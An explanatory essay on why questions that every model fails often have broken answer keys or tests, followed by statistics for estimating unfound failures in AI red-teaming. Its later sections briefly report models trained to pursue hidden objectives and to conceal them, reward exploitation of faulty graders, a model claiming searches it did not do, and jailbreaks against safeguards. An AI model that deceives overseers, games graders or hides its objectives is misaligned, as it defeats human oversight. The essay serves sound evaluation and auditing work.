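The questions that survived screening for Humanity's Last Exam are also limited as evidence of difficulty, because each came from someone who already had an answer. A specialist in hummingbird anatomy might need only a minute to answer a question that stumps every model and nearly every other person. By contrast, no mathematician was known to have solved the 68 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom selected. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 3% on the Erdős problems.

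## Checking whether the questions every model fails are correct

Each contributor to Humanity's Last Exam supplied the answer to their own question. If that answer was wrong, the screening models were marked wrong even if they had all solved the question, and reviewers then received it as a difficult one. Researchers call a wrong answer in a benchmark's key a *label error*. A filter that keeps the questions models fail tends to collect label errors, because a model can pass a wrongly keyed question only by giving the same wrong answer.

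The better a model is, the more likely it is that a question it fails is flawed. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them, or 5%. A model that solves 90% of the other 950 and never matches a wrong answer in the key fails 145 questions, and the key is wrong for 34% of those. A better model that solves 98% of the 950 fails only 69 questions, and the key is wrong for 72% of those.

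### Images that 66 classifiers got wrong

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect in image recognition with a formula that holds for any filter:

error share among survivors = original error share × (fraction of wrongly labelled items that survive ÷ fraction of all items that survive)

In the first example above, this is 5% × (100% ÷ 14.5%), or 34%.

Guo used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, where each image has one label from 1,000 classes. Two other projects had already asked people to relabel all of these images. Guo relied mainly on ReImageNet, whose annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counted an original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belonged to that class. By this measure, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

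All 66 classifiers in the main analysis failed the same 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the total. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. The formula gives the fraction of wrongly labelled images that survived as 61% × 3.8% ÷ 11.1%, or about 21%. For correctly labelled images, it gives 39% × 3.8% ÷ 88.9%, or about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about twelve times as likely to survive. On the other four fifths of the wrongly labelled images, at least one classifier agreed with the wrong label, perhaps because that label named something that looked similar.

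Only 11% of the surviving images were the difficult ones that such a filter is meant to find, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name one of them and still be marked wrong. For 71% of the surviving images, at least one of the 66 classifiers named something that was in the picture.

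Repeating the test would not have exposed the wrong labels, because extra attempts can show that a model failed a question by bad luck but not that the answer key is wrong. When Guo gave the same classifiers eight new random views of each surviving example, they produced the original label only 0.7% of the time.

The exact figures depend on who did the relabelling. Under the second set of new labels, called ReaL, 15.7% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 69% of those on the survivors. The two sets differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, but in both, the error rate is much higher among the survivors than among all images.

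### Stricter filters and more label errors

Guo tried 482 filters of varying strictness. Each time the share of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. If every wrongly labelled image had survived, the factor would have been 2, so stricter filters also removed some wrongly labelled images, but a smaller share of them than of correctly labelled ones.

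For example, the older classifier ResNet-50 alone fails on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Going from a quarter of the images to 3.8% takes about 2.6 halvings. Each halving achieved by adding classifiers multiplies the share of wrong labels by 1.34, which predicts 28% × 1.34^2.6, or about 60%. The measured share was 61%.

A common way to find label errors is to pick images whose labels classifiers assign a low probability. When Guo picked the same number of images this way, 58% had wrong labels. The filter for difficult images therefore found label errors about as well as a method designed to find them.

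Guo fitted a curve to the filters built from the 66 classifiers. The curve's predictions for filters built from 36 other classifiers were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Guo then applied the filtering rules of three published benchmarks to the relabelled ImageNet images.

| Benchmark whose rule Guo applied | Images that survived | Wrong labels among them | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
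| ImageNet-Hard: one model fails on all 324 zoomed views | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A: one model fails on ten views, with 200 possible answers | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |

The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule was far too high because the model could choose among only 200 classes, so it couldn't confuse an image with any of the other 800, whether the label was right or wrong. Fewer images survived, but the share with wrong labels hardly changed. When the model could choose from all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had wrong labels, within four points of the prediction.

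On two other image sets, the strictest filters let through more label errors than the curve predicted. In ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed had wrong labels, compared with a predicted 46%. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes, only 0.8% of labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images that passed one strict filter were mislabelled. The best classifiers on CIFAR-10 make so few real mistakes that many of their apparent mistakes are label errors. Similarly, on ImageNet, wrong labels made up 18% of the apparent mistakes of AlexNet, an early and weak classifier, but 42% of those of the most accurate classifier.

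### Checks after filtering

These replays show what a filter lets through before anyone checks what remains. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photographs of single objects after the filtering. No full relabelling of ImageNet-A exists, so one annotator judged 200 of its images for Guo without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 140 of them, and 10% of those had a wrong label, about the same as the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole.

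The released benchmark therefore shows no measurable build-up of label errors. But the sample is small, and between 7% and 37% of its labels are wrong, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images are mislabelled. The label error rate for the same 200 classes in ImageNet is only 6.5%.

AdVQA is stronger evidence that checking works. People wrote its questions about pictures to fool a model, and its makers then showed each question to other people and dropped the ones that could not be answered from the picture. Only 10.5% of the AdVQA questions were disputed, meaning that no answer came from at least half of the annotators, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary set of questions about pictures with ten human answers to each. Guo had expected AdVQA's answers to be the more disputed. When Guo filtered VQA v2 with six models and without this human check, the disputed share rose from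 19% to 66%, much as annotators disagreed more about the questions that AFLite kept.

ImageNet-Hard also leaves out 2,280 images judged doubtful, but many label errors remain. Of its images that come from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet when Guo accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each image, the best classifier's score rose by just one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifier gained credit for 26% of its earlier failures but lost credit for 13% of its earlier successes, where it had matched a wrong label. With the original labels also accepted, its score rose by eight points. No classifier in the top ten moved more than two places under the stricter scoring.

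So a total score can be nearly right even when many of the failures it counts are not real. About half of the best classifier's original failures were on images for which none of the accepted answers was correct. Anyone studying those failures to learn what is difficult for the classifier would often be studying labeling mistakes.

### Programming tasks with faulty tests

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software problem and a copy of the code from before developers fixed it. The model writes a fix, which counts as correct only if the code then passes all the tests. OpenAI made this benchmark in 2024 by assigning three engineers to review each of 1,699 problems from an older set, then keeping 500.

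OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, done partly because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

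The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

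About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If they were all impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. The engineers found no serious fault in the other 56 audited problems, so those are more likely to be hard. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, so the audit doesn't show how much more common faults are among the problems o3 failed.

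A model may solve a faulty problem because it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the facts that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software and that hidden tests would check for it. Passing a test that nobody could pass from the description alone is evidence that a model memorised the answer.

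OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated check flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark). A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

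Some of these faults make a task easier, because the tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Lenient tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Without these tasks, both totals fall to roughly a quarter of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a separate auditor, who judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best models had already scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

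### Humanity's Last Exam

The formula suggests that label errors could be common in Humanity's Last Exam. Only about 19% of the attempted submissions got past the screening models. If 5% of all submissions had a wrong answer, and the models matched none of those answers, then about 27% of the questions sent on to expert review would have had a wrong answer. The 5% is only an assumption, but it shows how such a filter can turn an error rate that would hardly matter in an ordinary test into a serious one.

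Checking answers to such specialised questions takes a lot of expert time. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,500 questions. The auditors accepted 668 without changes and corrected 1,143. With the experts and evidence available, they could not settle whether the other 689 were valid, so they kept these as a separate, uncertain group.

The auditors corrected or left uncertain 1,832 of the 2,500 questions, but not all of those questions necessarily had wrong answers. The auditors checked the components of each question separately, so a correction may have concerned something other than the final answer. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% with tools, or about 1,855 correct answers, also suggests that most of the original answers were usable. Even if the model got all 668 accepted questions right, it must have matched the original answer to about 1,190 of the others. It could have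 matched wrong answers only by memorising them or making the same mistakes as the contributors.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. A model could score higher on this version because the answer key has fewer errors or because there are fewer difficult questions.

### Patterns in who fails

Auditors can't have experts check every question in a large benchmark, so they use the models' answers to choose which questions to check. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. In the four-parameter version, the chance that a model of ability s answers a question correctly is c + (d − c) × σ(a(s − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply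 the chance changes when ability is near b. The chance is close to c for very weak models, which mostly guess, and close to d for very strong ones.

On a difficult question with four options and a correct key, weak models might score 25% by guessing while the strongest score 95%. If the key is wrong, weak models still score about 25%, but the strongest might score 3% because they agree on the right answer, which is marked wrong. Both questions could have the same low average score, but d would be close to 1 for the difficult question and close to 0 for the one with the wrong key.

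In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this idea to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they tested whether the answers fitted a curve better with d fixed at 1 or at 0. They excluded items with no clear best answer from the 200 that most strongly fitted 0 over 1, and found that 95% of the rest had a wrong key. In all, 874 items fitted 0 better, and 81% of those had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other items. However, GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each key, so it may share any misconception that strong models have in common.

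The method can't be used on items that every model fails, because it relies on differences between models. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every general-purpose model's answer differed from the answer key, and checked them by hand. They classed 22 as mislabelled and 5 as having no clear best answer, so none was a valid difficult question.

Nearly all of the 27 came from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. RM-Bench varies the length and style of the responses automatically. As a result, when the request was for a recipe, the response labeled better was sometimes a single sentence, while the one labeled worse gave ingredients and steps. Exams written by experts don't vary their answers this way, so when every model fails an exam question, that is probably weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong.

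Errors also spread when benchmark makers reuse old questions. One question is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but it isn't among the options, and the key lists 150. Land and Bikel traced the mistake to GSM8K, an older set of school mathematics problems. Even a model that is good at arithmetic can fail this question in every benchmark that includes it.

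A simpler warning sign is strong models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61 cases. Agreement is weaker evidence of a wrong key on harder questions. MMLU is an old test and easy for these models, so they rarely share a mistake on it, but shared mistakes are more common on questions near the limit of their ability.

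Another approach is to make the questions easier. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in four multiple-choice benchmarks with the names of unrelated cities. Three small models then answered nearly every question correctly, and their average score on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. Song and Park reviewed the 30 questions that still caused failures. The city names had caused 21 of these, for instance in questions that asked which option did not fit. The other nine questions appeared to have real faults, including three wrong answer keys.

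This method misses most faults. Experts had independently identified nine flawed questions among 373 from MMLU, and the city names exposed only two of them. The misses are unsurprising when the answer key is wrong. If the key says that a spider has six legs, and the options are "six", "Oslo", "Lima" and "Cairo", a model will choose "six" and be marked correct.

### Telling a difficult question from a broken one

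An auditor can begin by comparing the answers the models gave. If the answers are scattered, the question may be difficult or unclear. If the strongest models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key needs checking. Defect rates from other datasets are a poor guide because they vary so much. In *MMGist*, for example, 27.8% of the questions that all twelve models failed were defective, less than half the rate among the ImageNet survivors.

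An expert then has to judge the question, preferably before reading what any model wrote about it, because a persuasive argument can make a bad answer key look right. In Land and Bikel's study, GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted other models' defence of a key when the researchers thought no single answer was best. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers studied the task, tests and reference solution and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis.

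The expert should also ask whether a perfect solver could work out the answer key's requirements from the information the model received. A vague description can be fair if the rest of the material makes its meaning clear. OpenAI gave its investigating agents the whole code repository because nearby code and the project's conventions often show what a short description means. But a programmer could not have worked out the name `get_annotation` from reading that material.

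Auditors can also delete valid questions by mistake. Six of the 165 questions that Land and Bikel used from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fitted the pattern of a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel treated all six as valid because experts wrote the test and its answers are hard to judge without expertise in the subject. Weak models guessed on these questions, while strong models tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. Test makers who deleted every flagged question would lose the ones that reveal a mistake strong models share. However, nobody rechecked the six answer keys, so some may be wrong.

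AI judges can also miss wrong labels. Guo had two strong models judge the ImageNet-A images that the annotator had checked. The annotator found 14 wrong labels, and the two models jointly flagged only one of them.

Deleting difficult questions by mistake also undoes much of the benefit of deleting broken ones. Suppose every model fails 100 questions, of which 60 are broken and 40 are difficult. If an auditor removes 90% of the broken questions and 20% of the difficult ones, 6 broken and 32 difficult questions remain, so 16% of the rest are broken. If the auditor removes 80% of the difficult ones instead, 6 broken and 8 difficult questions remain, so 43% are broken. The most difficult questions are at particular risk of being deleted because few experts can confirm their answers. The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam may include some of its hardest questions as well as broken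 ones.

Some survivors are still difficult after their labels are carefully checked. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed, and kept only the 444 that, according to both sets of new labels, show the labelled object and nothing else from the list of classes. This rule also discarded many correctly labelled images that show several objects. The 36 classifiers not used in the filtering scored 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

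## What red-teaming can say about the failures it did not find

When a red team's last round finds nothing new, the team knows only how many attempts it made and what the earlier ones found. It can use this to estimate how often more attempts of the same kind would succeed, but not to tell which failures remain or how serious they are.

### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and each has probability p of producing one. The chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, the chance of getting no harmful answers would be less than 5%. So after n attempts with no harmful answer, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on p, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

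A thousand clean attempts therefore give an upper limit of 0.3%. In a service that handles a million similar requests a day, that limit would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million clean attempts.

The attempts must also be independent. If the thousand attempts are rewordings of ten ideas, and every version of an idea gets the same result, the testers have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26%.

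### Counting the failures seen once

Most red teams find some failures and want to know how likely the next trial is to reveal a new kind of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If a team runs 2,000 trials and sees 18 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 18/2,000, or 0.9%.

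To see why this works, suppose the 2,000 trials are shuffled into a random order. The last trial shows a new kind of failure only if no other trial shows that kind. This is true of 18 trials, so the last one has an 18 in 2,000 chance of showing a new kind. One more trial should have almost the same chance of showing a new kind.

The Good-Turing estimate can be far off in a small test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on its error that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds. For 2,000 trials, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 11.4 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The actual error is usually much smaller, but an estimate of zero never proves safety. If the 2,000 trials had shown no failures, the estimate would be zero, but the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of 0.15%.

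The result also depends on how testers sort failures into kinds. If a second team sorts the 18 failures into six kinds with three examples each, the estimate for the same model falls from 0.9% to zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as a new kind if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it.

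Even a correct estimate gives testers little information about how hard each remaining failure is to find. A 0.9% chance could come from nine failures that each occur once in 1,000 trials, or from 9,000 that each occur once in a million. In both cases, testers would expect to run about 111 trials to find the next failure. But fixing that failure would remove a ninth of the remaining risk in the first case and almost none in the second.

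### Deciding when to stop

Testers usually check their results as they go and stop when the estimated chance of failure looks low enough, so they are likely to stop during a lucky streak, when the estimate is below the true chance. Li and colleagues therefore derived an upper limit on that chance that stays valid no matter how often testers check it or when they stop.

They tried it on records of real people working with AI coding agents. An AI judge identified the failures, and the researchers sorted these into 538 kinds. Because they drew sessions at random from a set of 4,961, they could calculate the true chance of a new kind of failure at every step. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated tests, each with 3,000 sessions, the limit stayed above the true chance throughout, compared with the promised 95%.

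The chance of a new kind of failure was about 15% at the start, but it still took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%. In another version, a cheap judge labelled most sessions and a trusted one checked only some of them. This cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

All these methods count a wrong file name and a deleted database as equal failures unless testers tally them separately. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

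### Estimates from fuzzing

Software testers had already used the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much a fuzzer had missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to surveying insects in a rainforest, with each generated input as a captured insect and each path through the program as a species. If the fuzzer has found no vulnerability, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it does something new. He fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates grew more accurate with more inputs.

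But many fuzzers adapt by keeping inputs that reach new code and trying variations on them, so their chance of finding a particular flaw can rise during the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. When the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, an engineer might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does.

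Human red teams adapt as well. A team might find nothing for two weeks, then have an idea that leads to ten new failures in the third. The Good-Turing estimate at the end of the second week would have been low, because it applies to attempts like those the team had already made.

The estimate can also be too high. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th run of a program enters a part that no earlier run had reached, and the number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, testers who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping. A red team should similarly count a conversation that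 reveals five new failures as one trial, not five.

### Attempts the testers never made

Both the rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate apply only to the search profile that produced the data. If a team tests a model only in English, 2,000 clean attempts give no upper bound on how often it fails in Welsh. Bishop's calculations for the reactor software showed how much a change in profile can matter.

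Testers can correct for a known difference between their requests and users' requests. Suppose half of a red team's requests concern coding, but only 5% of users' requests do. The testers can give each failure on a coding request a tenth of its normal weight. The method of Li and colleagues allows such corrections if the testers know both proportions and included every type of request that users make.

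Nobody knows the corresponding proportions for attackers, who choose whatever seems most likely to work. For fuzzing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer. Defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against people who adapted to them. These defences include classifiers that, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

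### Forecasting from near misses

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that safety training can make unsafe behaviour rarer without eliminating it. A model that refuses a request once might refuse it every time, or might comply once in 10,000 tries. A test that records only whether each request succeeded does not distinguish these cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer. They used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of requests.

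Jones and colleagues' method assumes a regular pattern among the riskiest requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, or 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. In general, the method assumes that −log p, where p is the riskiest request's chance of producing a harmful answer, falls as a power of the number of requests. They fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the small test.

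Researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes and models. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests were too low 72% of the time.

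A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that found no failures, with no forecast, would give much less warning. Small probabilities can also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked whether they contained key information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. All the large sets of requests came from the same source as the small ones, so the results don't show how well the method would predict the success of attackers who learn from the model's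 refusals.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can estimate failures in ordinary use by starting from what users ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those after the new model's release.

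Replaying conversations also makes it harder for the model to notice that it is being tested and behave differently. A detector classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the real service. So even with realistic requests, a clean test can be misleading if the model's tools behave differently in the test.

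After GPT-5.4's release, an automated audit of about 700,000 sampled replies found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues had calculated beforehand that such a result would rule out any new kind occurring in more than about 0.003% of replies. This limit is about seven times what the rule of three gives for 700,000 trials, mainly because they assumed only that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, not any that appeared once. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds.

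The first assumption is the weaker one. The main evidence for it is that the audit, applied to replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, would have caught the calculator habit before that model's release. But that behaviour was fairly common, and a subtler one might appear a hundred times without the audit detecting it. Testing is also likely to miss very rare failures, even those the audit could detect. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

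### Planting faults to test the searchers

Researchers can find out how much auditors miss by planting faults and checking how many the auditors find. Suppose developers estimate from experience that one model in ten has a hidden objective. An audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to 2.7% if auditors find 75% of such objectives, but only to 9.1% if they find 10%.

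In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. The objective was to get high scores from the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training, even where those systems scored answers wrongly. The three teams that discovered the objective had access to the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which failed to discover it, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

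With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Only one team had restricted access, so its failure might have been due to its members or bad luck rather than the access limits. Still, many outside red teams have the same restricted access, so the three successes are weak evidence about what such teams would find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made larger comparisons possible by providing 56 models with planted behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts, which fits the earlier evidence that varied searches find more.

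The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Further training the models not to confess made the audits harder still. An auditor's detection rate for planted faults is therefore a good guide to its rate for real faults only if the two kinds are similar, and nobody knows which kind of planted fault a real one would resemble.

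### Hours of expert work

The time experts need to break a system is more direct evidence of difficulty, because it measures effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and focused on biological misuse. They took 10 minutes to find one for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one.

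Each figure describes a single success, so luck could have affected both. If the two systems were equally hard to break and success came at random at a constant rate, the second would have only about a 2% chance of taking at least 40 times as long as the first. A real difference is therefore more likely, although the institute may have chosen this pair because the contrast was so large.

The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in total effort. The testers broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. For the second system, they had to develop a new jailbreak. But the first system was that easy to break for an attacker who can read what others have published.

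The progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the leader of the institute's red team, puts the time needed to break the safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A system can thus be hard to break for one type of request and easy for another. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That may reflect better protection outside biology, but one result on a different system doesn't establish a trend.

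The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work developers put into safeguards. So a newer model is not necessarily harder to break.

Some recent safeguards have withstood much longer searches. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new design in which testers found 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt than in the older one. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got a later version to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

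The rule of three, applied to hours instead of attempts, gives an upper limit of about one complete break per 570 hours. This assumes a constant chance of success per hour and counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. The 570 hours are not directly comparable with the UK institute's seven, because the standards for success differ. The limit covers only complete breaks, and an attacker who needs the answer to just one of the eight questions might succeed much sooner.
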